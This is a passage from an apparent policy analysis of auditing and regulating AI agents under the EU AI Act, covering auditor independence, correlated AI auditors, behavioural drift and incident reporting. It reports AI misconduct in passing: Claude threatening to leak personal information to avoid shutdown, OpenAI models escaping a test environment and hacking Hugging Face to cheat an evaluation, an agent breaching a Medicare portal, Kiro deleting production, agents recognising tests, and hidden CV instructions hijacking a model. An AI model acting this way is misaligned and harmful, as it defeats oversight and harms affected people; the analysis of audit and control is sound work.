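Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only query a model miss too much. An auditor could submit thousands of CVs without finding the rare wording that makes the model ignore its instructions. With access to the model's internals, the auditor can calculate which changes to the input are most likely to cause a failure. The auditor can also retrain a copy of the model to see whether a capability that seems absent is only suppressed.

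Developers worry that giving auditors access to a model could leak its weights, which may have been expensive to produce. Casper and colleagues suggest technical, physical and legal safeguards. For example, the auditor could run white-box tests on the developer's computers without being able to copy the weights. This addresses much of the security concern, but the developer still controls the computers that produce the evidence.

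For questions about agency, the installed system is often a better starting point than the model, because an auditor cannot tell from the weights which mailbox an employer has connected or whether an approval step is active. White-box access matters more when the auditor wants to know how the agent might behave in unusual situations or whether it recognises tests. The recruitment agent's provider may be unable to provide this access, because a firm that rents a model over the internet usually has only query access.

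### The rules for large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, these companies must pay for an audit at least once a year and give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor must not have provided related non-audit services to the company in the previous year, and may not audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years or charge a fee that depends on the result. The company must publish the report but can remove confidential information.

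Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers access data that a platform does not publish, to study risks to society such as the spread of illegal content. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and be able to protect the data. Researchers who meet most of these conditions can access data that is already public on the platform.

The AI Act has no equivalent of either article for a recruitment agent. Hartmann and colleagues want the Act amended to provide for third-party audits and for access to data and models, at least for high-risk systems. They also want campaign groups and investigative journalists to have access under the Digital Services Act.

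Large accounting firms carried out most of the first platform audits, which became public in late 2024. Hartmann and colleagues' terminology makes these second-party audits because each platform chooses and pays its auditor, even though the law requires the auditor to be independent. Hartmann and colleagues warn of "audit washing", in which an auditor caters to its client's interests, and cite scholars who fear that powerful companies could capture their auditors.

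The auditors also had to assess compliance with duties that set no clear standard, such as the duty of platforms to take reasonable and effective measures against risks to society. Many duties for high-risk agents are similarly vague, including the duty to make human oversight effective, so auditors checking agents each year would have the same problem.

The Commission has had to enforce researchers' access rights. In December 2025, it fined the platform X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers' access to public data. Providers would probably resist a right of access to AI agents in a similar way, and most researchers could not afford a long dispute.

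A small company that sells one scheduling or ranking tool could not easily afford the yearly audit that a large platform pays for. Giving researchers access would raise further problems, because an agent's logs contain job applications and not just public posts. These are reasons to limit the audit duty to agents with many users or particularly consequential powers. They are weaker reasons to have no outside audit at all, since a narrow check of an agent's permissions and a sample of its logs would cost far less.

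### Three kinds of independence

Professional codes usually treat an auditor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that this is too crude for AI agents, especially when the auditor uses AI too. They grade three things, each from 0 to 3: who controls the auditor, which technical components it shares with the audited agent, and who could have altered the evidence without detection.

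| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What it shares with the agent | Who could alter the evidence undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, tools, safeguards and hosting | The agent itself |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but a different model version | The operator or the provider |
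| 2 | A separate organisation paid by the audited company | At most a cloud service | A provider that fabricates a record before it enters the protected log |
| 3 | A party appointed and paid by someone else, with enforceable access | No component that learns from data, and no common route for the evidence | Someone who compromises the secure hardware that produces the records |

The second column matters because systems with the same components tend to fail together. Suppose hidden text in a CV causes the recruitment agent to rank that candidate first. If the auditor checks the ranking with the same model, the text may have the same effect on that model, so even a completely honest audit firm can miss the fault.

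Grade 2 evidence requires signed records and a checkpoint of the log held by an outside witness, which together expose later changes. Grade 3 also requires secure hardware to attest which program produced each record, so the provider cannot invent a record before it enters the log. The mail gateway in the email case keeps a second record of what the agent sent, but if the employer can edit the gateway's log, it is only grade 1 evidence for a claim about the employer.

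An audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. If an employer hires an accounting firm that runs the agent's own model on logs with an outside witness, the grades are 2, 0 and 2, so the overall grade is 0. Two other rules keep companies from claiming too much. If either side will not disclose its components, the second grade cannot exceed 1. A named person must issue the final opinion, although AI can collect and analyse the evidence.

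Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to state whether the observation finished, what it covered and what it left out, so that a high evidence grade doesn't hide a gap in coverage. They describe a checking tool that stopped reading files at a fixed size of about eight megabytes. For 74 web addresses, it had read exactly up to that limit, so the fingerprints it calculated could be correct and still cover only part of each file.

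In applying their grades to the AI Act, they give internal control a 1 for control of the auditor and assessment by a notified body a 3. For biometric systems, the 3 should be a 2, because the provider normally chooses and pays its notified body, which fits their own description of grade 2. Public supervision makes notified bodies more trustworthy than ordinary contractors, but it does not remove the commercial relationship. Internal control could also be a 0 if the people who built the agent also review it.

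### Nine auditors who count as 1.8

An obvious response to an unreliable AI auditor is to use several. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey statistics for the effective number of independent auditors:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of auditors, and ρ is the correlation between the mistakes of any two of them. At a ρ of 0 they err independently, and at a ρ of 1 they always miss the same faults. For nine auditors with a correlation of 0.5:

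9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 9 / 5 = 1.8

The average verdict of these nine auditors varies by chance as much as the average verdict of 1.8 independent auditors would. Adding more auditors would hardly help, because at this correlation the equivalent number of independent auditors can never exceed 2. If the correlation were 0.1, the nine would be equivalent to 5 independent auditors.

The example is realistic for one kind of AI panel. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine language models from seven model families judged generated text and together supplied the equivalent of only about two independent votes. The formula then gives a correlation of about 0.44. Buying models from several vendors may therefore add much less independence than it appears to. The models were judging text, not auditing agents, so the correlation for audits could be higher or lower.

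The formula also doesn't determine how many faults every auditor on a panel would miss. Suppose each of nine auditors misses 10% of faults and the correlation is 0.44. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that all nine would miss 4.6% of faults if there are some faults that no model can detect. If faults instead differ gradually in difficulty, all nine would miss only about 0.9%. Comparing auditors two at a time cannot distinguish these cases, so finding out would require testing larger panels on planted faults.

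For checking many claims about agents, a simple program is better than another model. A script that matches every rejection email to an approval does not interpret language, so instructions hidden in a CV cannot affect it. It also shares no model with the agent, though errors in the records it reads can still affect its results. It checks only what it was written to check, so it would not detect that the approved rejections were unfair.

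### The 5.9% figure

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate from assumed values that a conventional internal audit would find and report 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. They did not audit a working agent or count real faults.

Their imaginary agent matches purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts, and reports anything suspicious. An internal audit team checks it with a second agent from the same model family, using the provider's logs. The calculation concerns faults that the first agent has already missed:

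1. Each agent misses 10% of faults. If their mistakes were independent, the second agent would catch 90% of what the first had missed.
2. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90% of the second agent's misses have causes it shares with the first. This reduces its catch rate to 9.9%.
3. They assume that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it catches. Multiplying 0.6 by 9.9% gives 5.9%.

With other plausible values for the last two assumptions, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation also leaves out faults that the human auditors would find by their own testing. It therefore does not show that internal audits of agents miss 94% of problems.

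The figure applies to two of the four kinds of fault in the example: a hidden instruction in a supplier's note and a duplicate invoice with a changed payee. The calculated rate is zero for the other two, an operator rewriting the log and the two agents secretly coordinating. Whatever values replace the 90% and the 60%, the rate stays at zero because the calculation assumes that such faults leave no reliable trace in the provider's logs. That assumption is reasonable for a rewritten log but more debatable for coordination.

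The comparison between types of auditor is more useful than any single percentage. In the model, an outside firm that uses the agent's own AI model family and tamper-evident records finds 8.9% of the kind of fault it handles worst. An internal team with a different AI model, fixed checks and better-protected records finds 51.6%, or 30.6% under a less generous assumption about what the fixed checks add. A buyer might gain more from changing the auditor's tools than the auditor's employer. But the model simply assumes that an internal team reports 60% of its findings, and the true share might be close to zero in a company where managers punish people for reporting bad news.

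The same results show a weakness in using the lowest grade as the overall grade. The internal team has an overall grade of 1, but under the main assumptions it outperforms an audit graded 2 in every column, which finds 45.8%. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that their thresholds are provisional and require auditors to publish all three grades, which a buyer should read separately.

### Voluntary audits of AI companies

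Some of the deepest outside access so far has come from agreements between AI companies and independent evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of safety and security claims made by developers of the most capable models, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

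In November 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's own risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

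Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it thought publication could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement on the central point. The assessment still gave the public an outsider's disagreement with Anthropic's published account, which Anthropic alone could not have provided. A contract for an agency audit could protect this benefit by letting the company redact evidence but not conclusions, and by requiring the auditor to say what kind of evidence is missing.

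In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents, after two outside researchers tested the system for three weeks with deep access.

These examples weaken the claim that companies cannot safely give outsiders close access, but they give less reason to expect that companies will generally grant it. A leading AI company has a reputation to protect and can assign engineers to help an evaluator, whereas a small firm that makes a recruitment agent may have no staff to spare and face no public pressure to agree. A company that volunteers for one audit can also usually refuse the next.

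### What the AI Office can examine

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the information it has requested is not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts. These powers apply from 2 August 2026, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

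Staffing is a clear constraint. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported in July that the evaluation unit had 36 people. They would have to examine models from companies that employ thousands, and new models appear every few months. The amended Act requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but sets no number. Independent experts could do some of this work, if enough of them are qualified and do not work for the companies concerned.

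To find out what a recruitment agent can do with an employer's database, the AI Office needs its separate powers over AI systems, because evaluating the underlying model under Article 92 would not by itself show this. Those powers cover agents whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer, and systems built into the largest platforms. Under Article 75a, AI Office officials can also inspect business premises, copy records and question staff. If a company does not submit to an inspection ordered by decision, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

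Article 75a(7) also lets the AI Office appoint independent external experts and auditors. Neither the provider nor the employer would appoint such an auditor, so it could get the highest grade for who controls it. It would still need its own tools and protected records to do well on the other two criteria. Until the high-risk requirements apply in December 2027, there would be few duties for it to check when auditing a recruitment agent.

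National authorities supervise agents from independent firms, but the amendment gives them no matching power to appoint outside auditors. If a national authority suspects a breach by an agent that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office must say within four months whether it will.

The AI Office's first serious use of its powers may be to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had reportedly already asked them how they contain and test their models.

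Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these tests, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. That definition does not obviously cover a test in which an agent accidentally escapes and breaks into another company's live system, even though the agent has then acted in the real world. The exemption would be harder to invoke for a model that was already on sale when the company tested it.

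## Reliability, change and incidents after deployment

An audit of the recruitment agent in March covers the agent only as it was then. By June, the supplier may have replaced the model, the employer may have connected the agent to the payroll system, and the agent may have saved notes on thousands of applications. Under Article 44 of the Act, a notified body's certificate lasts at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for Annex III systems, but a provider's own assessment of its recruitment agent has no expiry date. Because an agent may change every month, an audit report should name the changes that would make it invalid rather than rely on a date alone.

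### Accuracy, robustness and consistency

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout its life. The European Commission's *Article 15* page summarises robustness as resilience to errors, inconsistencies and faults. The article sets no figures, and its second paragraph, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*, leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that a system that meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

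Gardhouse and colleagues argue that accuracy is a poor measure for agents because it requires a standard for telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. Their example is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, equity and local priorities. No single allocation is clearly correct, so nobody can calculate what percentage of the agent's decisions are correct.

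Some of the recruitment agent's tasks have a right answer, such as checking whether a CV lists a required licence, but others often do not, such as ranking two good candidates. A provider could report error rates for the factual tasks. For the ranking, it could report how often the agent agrees with experienced recruiters and how often the recruiters agree with one another. If recruiters agree with one another on only 70% of pairs of candidates, an agent that agrees with them on 72% is doing reasonably well. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against reporting a single accuracy figure than against measuring accuracy at all.

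Even for factual tasks, a high accuracy figure can mislead if it describes single steps. Suppose the agent takes 12 actions on each application, gets each one right 99% of the time, and makes its errors independently. The chance that all 12 are right is 0.99<sup>12</sup>, or about 88.6%. Out of 400 applications a day, about 45 would contain at least one error. An auditor should ask whether the declared accuracy refers to steps or to finished applications.

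The Act does not define consistency. Gardhouse and colleagues, drawing on *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025), explain that in practice it usually means low variation in accuracy or robustness over time, so it shares the weaknesses of those measures. Consistency is also not always good. An agent that misjudges every foreign qualification in the same way is perfectly consistent, but it shuts out a particular group, which a less consistent agent making as many errors at random would not do.

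Gardhouse and colleagues consider robustness the best fit for agents, because it concerns how stable behaviour is as conditions change. They object that the Act treats it narrowly, covering backups, fail-safe plans and, for systems that keep learning, biased outputs that influence later decisions. They give examples of failures that backups would not prevent. Pricing algorithms at German petrol stations colluded, raising margins at drivers' expense. In a simulated company, Claude read in emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the plan. Article 9, which requires continuous risk management, covers more failures of this kind, but only where the provider can reasonably reduce the risk through design, development or technical information.

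### One agent in two offices

Anthropic's office shop, which Claude ran in two trials in 2025, shows how much reliability can depend on the setting. In the first trial, Claude offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and tried to contact Anthropic's security team when told it was a computer program. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices but lost money at the Wall Street Journal, where it ordered live fish. Gardhouse and colleagues put the loss at over $1,000, although the newspaper article they cite has "hundreds of dollars" in its headline.

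The comparison was not controlled, because each office had different customers. Gardhouse and colleagues mention that some customers found creative ways to derail Claude. But an employer's applicants will also differ from the provider's testers, and some will try to manipulate the agent. A provider that tested its recruitment agent on applications to a bank has weak evidence of how the agent would perform for a restaurant chain.

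Article 15 requires a system to perform consistently throughout its lifetime but does not mention consistency between workplaces. Its robustness requirement partly covers this, because it applies to faults that arise from a system's interaction with people and its environment. An auditor could check consistency between workplaces by running the same tests with each employer's job descriptions, settings and typical applications.

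### When a change requires a new assessment

Under Article 3(23), as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, a change to a system already on the market or in use is a substantial modification if it meets both of these conditions:

- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters its intended purpose.

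The system then needs a new conformity assessment, even if it stays with the same deployer (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 43*).

For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43(4) adds that changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them and their effect on performance in advance and included both in the technical documentation, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. The definition of substantial modification already excludes planned changes for every other system, but it does not specify how detailed the plan must be. A provider that writes "we may update the model" has foreseen an update in the everyday sense, but it cannot have assessed a model that does not exist yet. A sensible reading would therefore also require the provider to set the tests and pass marks for the new version beforehand.

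It is also unclear whether a change "affects" compliance only when it makes compliance worse. An upgraded model might rank candidates more accurately but write summaries so persuasive that recruiters stop checking them. The provider would have to repeat its tests of human oversight to find out whether this had happened.

Agents first sold before December 2027 stay exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. The preamble to the amending regulation makes no exception for changes planned in advance, and these agents may never have had a conformity assessment in which their providers could plan changes. Replacing the model could therefore end an older agent's exemption, even if the same replacement would be a routine planned update for a new agent.

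### Four changes to the recruitment agent

The table applies the definition to four common changes. The Act does not mention these examples, and the Commission or a court might decide some of them differently. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the developer or employer gives the model.

| Change | Probably needs no new assessment | Probably needs one |
|---|---|---|
| Model update by the supplier | A small fix that passes tests set out in the documentation | A new model that ranks candidates differently |
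| New tool | A different calendar with the same permissions | A tool that sends rejections without approval |
| Accumulated memory | Notes on one vacancy, which the agent deletes when it closes | Notes on recruiters' past choices that gradually alter the rankings |
| Changed system prompt | New job requirements in a field the provider has tested | An instruction to favour candidates without career breaks |

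A provider that rents its model over the internet may not know when the supplier updates it. The supplier may also withdraw the old version, so the provider cannot go back if the new one fails its tests. The written agreement that Article 25(4) requires between them could include notice of updates and a period when both versions are available.

Nannini and colleagues do not count an agent's choice of tool as a substantial modification if the tool comes from a documented catalogue and the provider has assessed its risks. Even adding web search, which only reads information, affects cybersecurity because it exposes the agent to instructions hidden in web pages. If the employer adds a tool and this is a substantial modification, the employer becomes the provider.

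Memory is harder to classify because nobody decides on a particular day to change the agent. Nannini and colleagues compare this with the test for software changes in the Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on EU product law. The Blue Guide test has three conditions:

1. The software changes the product's original functions, type or performance in a way the initial risk assessment did not anticipate.
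2. The hazard has changed or the risk has increased.
3. Someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

They argue that gradual change doesn't clearly meet any of these conditions, because the test assumes a distinct event such as a software update. The third condition is less of a problem than they suggest, since Article 43(4) applies even when the current deployer keeps using the agent. The first two are still difficult. An employer may notice in September that the rankings have changed since March without being able to say when the change became large enough to matter.

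Limits on an agent's memory would help because a provider could then test the agent with its memory full. Nannini and colleagues report that in February 2026 the Spanish data protection authority called for agents' memory to be separated by user and activity, with strict retention periods and the means to erase personal data. But erasing a candidate's data may alter later rankings, so the provider should record the erasure without keeping the data.

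System prompts are the easiest of the four to overlook, because an employer can edit one in seconds without changing the software. The instruction about career breaks would probably disadvantage women, and the provider's assessment is unlikely to have covered that risk. An auditor should compare the current prompt with the one the provider tested.

### The argument about untraceable drift

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift cannot currently go on the EU market. Drift here means a gradual shift in what an agent does, for example because it finds new ways to combine its tools or builds up memory. Their argument runs as follows:

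1. The provider must show that the agent meets the requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and must monitor it after sale.
2. The conformity assessment shows this only for the range of behaviour that the provider assessed.
3. An agent's behaviour can move outside that range during use.
4. If the provider cannot detect and describe such a shift, it cannot tell whether the agent is still within the range, or whether a substantial modification has occurred.
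5. The provider therefore cannot show that the agent meets the requirements, so it may not put the agent on the market.

Under the amended Act, the high-risk requirements apply to Annex III systems, including recruitment agents, only from December 2027, so the word "currently" is wrong for a recruitment agent. Nannini and colleagues called the requirements already binding in April 2026, when they expected the high-risk duties to apply that August.

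The first two premises follow fairly closely from the Act. The third is plausible for agents with lasting memory or broad tools, but less so for one that starts each application afresh with a fixed model and three tools. The argument could fail at the fourth. Nannini and colleagues cite a study in which Rath used an "Agent Stability Index" to measure drift in groups of language-model agents and found that performance degraded unevenly but measurably. They conclude that existing monitoring is not designed to detect this, which is a weaker claim than saying nobody could detect it.

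Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish goal autonomy, which stays with the user, from solution autonomy, which the user gives to the agent by letting it choose the means. They argue that supervision after the fact becomes ineffective for managing risk because the means are unpredictable. This is persuasive for a payment that nobody can recover, but less so for a ranking that shifts over six months, because comparing results over time is the obvious way to notice such a shift.

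### Making drift traceable

As a remedy, Nannini and colleagues propose that the provider save versions of the agent's tools, memory and policies at set intervals, compare the agent's behaviour with the results of the conformity assessment, and reassess it when the difference passes a threshold. For the recruitment agent, the provider could also declare permitted actions and acceptable error rates in advance.

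Repeated tests can separate drift from ordinary variation if they are large enough. Suppose the recruitment agent handles each test CV correctly with a probability of 90%, and the provider runs 200 CVs a week. The standard error, a measure of how much the result typically varies by chance, is:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.021

The weekly result will therefore often be about 2 percentage points above or below 90%. A fall to 87% could easily be chance, but a fall to 80% almost certainly is not. With 1,600 CVs, the standard error is 0.75 points, so a fall to 87% would be unlikely to be chance.

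The provider must compare each result with the original one, because a drop in accuracy of half a point a week looks minor each week but adds up to 13 points after 26 weeks. The provider also needs a fixed set of CVs and a sample of recent ones. If results worsen only on the recent sample, the cause is probably a change in the applicants rather than in the agent.

These measures have limits. A test set of CVs would not reveal that the agent had started emailing candidates' former employers, unless someone also compared its action logs with the declared list. An agent that recognises tests could pass them and still drift in real use. Saved versions are of little use for replaying a past decision if the supplier has withdrawn the model.

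Still, the reply narrows the conclusion. Limits enforced outside the model can prevent some kinds of drift, and version records and tests can reveal others. A provider could reasonably argue that it would notice important changes if it fixed the model, bounded the memory and blocked unlisted actions, but not if it let its agent find new tools and remember everything. Nannini and colleagues' argument is strongest for systems of several agents working together because, as they point out, no mature methods exist for validating tests of such systems.

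### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and to use the data to judge whether the system still complies. Where relevant, this includes how the system interacts with other AI systems. Much of the data must come from deployers, because the employer sees which rankings recruiters overturned and which candidates complained. The provider's contract should give it access to this information and include safeguards for candidates' personal data.

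The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so authorities can demand it but customers have no right to it. The Commission originally had the power to impose a common template. The amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before recruitment agents must comply. Its preamble cites flexibility for providers as one reason. An auditor may therefore find that two providers of similar agents measure different things. For example, one might track software crashes and the other overturned rankings.

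A useful plan for an agent would state what the provider measures, how often, which result triggers a new assessment and who decides. It would also cover blocked actions. If the email tool goes from blocking two attempts a day to blocking 50, the agent's behaviour has changed, even though nothing harmful has happened.

### Reporting serious incidents

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

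- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

For a recruitment agent, the third item matters most. A ranking that unlawfully discriminates against older applicants would qualify. An email that sends one candidate's file to another might also qualify, since the wording does not require a large breach.

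The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives these outer limits, counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
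| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days |

A provider can meet the deadline with an incomplete first report if a full one follows. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Before it informs the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider could easily do this by accident with an agent, for example by clearing its memory or rewriting its system prompt to stop the harm. Saving a copy first would let the provider act quickly and still keep the evidence.

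Reports normally go to the market surveillance authority where the incident occurred, or to the AI Office if that office supervises the agent. The market surveillance authority must take appropriate measures within seven days. Under Article 26(5), an employer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, and then the authorities.

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but only to high-risk systems, and the rules that make a recruitment agent high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The Act required guidance on reporting by 2 August 2025. The European Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025, and its Digital Omnibus proposal that November still listed the guidance as under preparation.

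If nobody knows where an incident occurred, which is likely with an agent that runs in the cloud, the draft guidance would have the provider use the deployer's business location, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance* describes a lighter regime for sectors with equivalent reporting duties, such as critical infrastructure. Providers there would use Article 73 only for breaches of fundamental rights and report all other incidents under the sector's own rules.

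### Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had escaped a secure test environment and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Stan reported that they did this to cheat on the evaluation. In June, an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November).

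If the same harm had occurred in the EU after all the Act's duties had taken effect, that would not by itself have brought the agents under the Act. The Act covers companies that put systems or models on the EU market, deployers in the EU, and foreign companies whose system's output is used there. It is debatable whether anyone "uses" the output of a foreign agent that breaks into a server in Paris. OpenAI's products are on the EU market, but an agent that exists only for an internal test may not be one of them.

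Article 73 would probably not apply in either case, because it covers only high-risk agents. An agent meant for solving test problems has no Annex III purpose, regardless of which systems it breaks into. If a high-risk recruitment agent exposed patients' data, its provider would have to report a likely breach of data protection duties within 15 days. A provider that knew of such a breach in June would have to report it by mid-July, so a September report would be more than six weeks late.

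The research exemptions could remove further duties. Article 2(6) exempts a system or model built and put into use only for scientific research and development. A model that a company also sells does not qualify, but a system built only for one experiment might. Article 2(8), which exempts research and testing before marketing, is more likely to matter.

Applying the Article 2(8) exemption to the Hugging Face incident requires separating the model from the agent. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, the exemption would not obviously cover OpenAI's duties for the model. But the agent, meaning Sol with the test's tools and instructions, was arguably a separate system that OpenAI had never put on sale. For the Medicare incident, much depends on whether the agent was doing ordinary work or being tested before release. The Commission's planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic may clarify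 how far the exemption reaches.

Other duties would still apply. Article 2(8) requires research to comply with other EU law, and makers of models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents. Under data protection law, the operator of a breached health portal would normally have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. If the operator has not noticed the breach, the company whose agent caused it may be the only one able to report it. An employer that uses an office or coding agent outside the high-risk category would need a contract that requires the provider to tell it about such incidents.

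## Extending high-risk duties to agentic systems

A coding agent that can delete a customer database is usually outside the high-risk class, so its provider has few duties under the Act. The company that made the underlying model may have more. If the model has systemic risk, Article 55 requires the company to assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU, report serious incidents, protect the model against cyberattacks, and evaluate it, including by adversarial testing. Many critics consider this too little and want heavier duties for agents themselves.

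### Duties that already apply outside the high-risk class

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through products built on those models. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it is below the Act's threshold for training computation, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's autonomy, tool use, size, training data and number of business users. Agency can therefore lead to heavier duties for a model's maker, but not for a company that builds an agent on the model.

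The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into detailed commitments. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused to sign. Signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. They must also look for other systemic risks arising from the model's capabilities.

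Several commitments concern agents directly. Signatories must test a model together with tools and other software, not only on single requests. Before release, they must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty, and hold the model back if it is not. Independent external evaluators must normally test the model too, although a company can go ahead without them if it has searched and found nobody qualified. The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents are much like those for high-risk systems, with an additional five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

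The Code is weaker on how to control an agent. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it only lists techniques for safe ecosystems of agents as possible safeguards and leaves the choice to the company. This reading is better than Nugteren's in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, which treats the techniques as required. Gardhouse and colleagues also find nothing in the Code on emergency stops or specific methods of overseeing agents.

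Even a perfect Code would leave a gap, because it covers only makers of the most advanced models and only very large-scale risks. A small firm that builds a coding agent on another company's advanced model has none of these duties. If its agent deletes one hospital supplier's records, the harm is serious but probably not systemic.

### The argument for counting agency

The case for extending the high-risk duties can be put in four steps:

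1. The Act gives AI systems their heaviest duties according to intended use.
2. The harm an agent can do also depends on what it is able to do and how independently it acts.
3. Some agents that could do serious harm have no use listed in Annex III.
4. The Act should therefore take agency into account when it classifies systems.

The intended-use test covers more agents than critics sometimes assume. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose agent is high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses, so the high-risk duties would already cover many browser and office agents. The agents left out are mainly those with a definite purpose that Annex III omits, such as coding or paying invoices, and general-purpose agents whose providers have carefully excluded high-risk uses. More agents would be left out if the final guidelines were softer or a court rejected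 the Commission's interpretation.

A second test could also add to the confusion over the first. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study by the appliedAI Initiative in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses. That study predates the final text of the Act, which is clearer in places. Some facts about agency are also easier to establish than a purpose. For example, checking the permissions on an agent's account shows whether it can delete a database.

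The usual objection to making agency a criterion is that the Act is meant to be technology-neutral. Nannini and colleagues argue that lawmakers defined AI systems by function so that they would not have to revise the definition whenever architectures changed. This is a good reason not to create a legal category for language models that call tools in a loop, since vendors would soon sell something slightly different. It is a weaker objection to asking what a system can change without a person's approval, because that question applies to any software.

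Agency alone is also a poor predictor of harm, since an agent that only posts briefings can safely run unattended. A sensible criterion would have to consider both an agent's independence and the consequences of what it can do.

There is some evidence that harmful agents fall outside Annex III, but it is limited. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe how Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud services. In February 2026, an agent running on the open-source software OpenClaw published an article attacking a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Annex III does not list writing code or writing articles as a high-risk use.

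Other laws address part of this problem. A cloud customer has a contract with its supplier, and the EU has separate rules on cybersecurity, defective products and personal data. But these protections mostly help after the damage is done, and they help some victims more than others. The volunteer, for example, had no contract with anyone and might have struggled to find out who was running the agent.

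### Whether the high-risk duties would help

Someone could accept the first three steps and still reject the conclusion, because it needs a further assumption: that the high-risk duties would actually reduce the harm agents do. Faroldi (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, a policy brief from the University of Pavia, doubts this. Article 9 has the provider identify risks from the intended purpose and from foreseeable misuse. Faroldi argues that this kind of assessment needs three things that general agents lack:

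- A stable purpose. "Helping users" is too broad to identify risks from, and anything narrower misdescribes the product.
- A limited set of misuses. An agent can combine harmless actions in ways that nobody anticipated.
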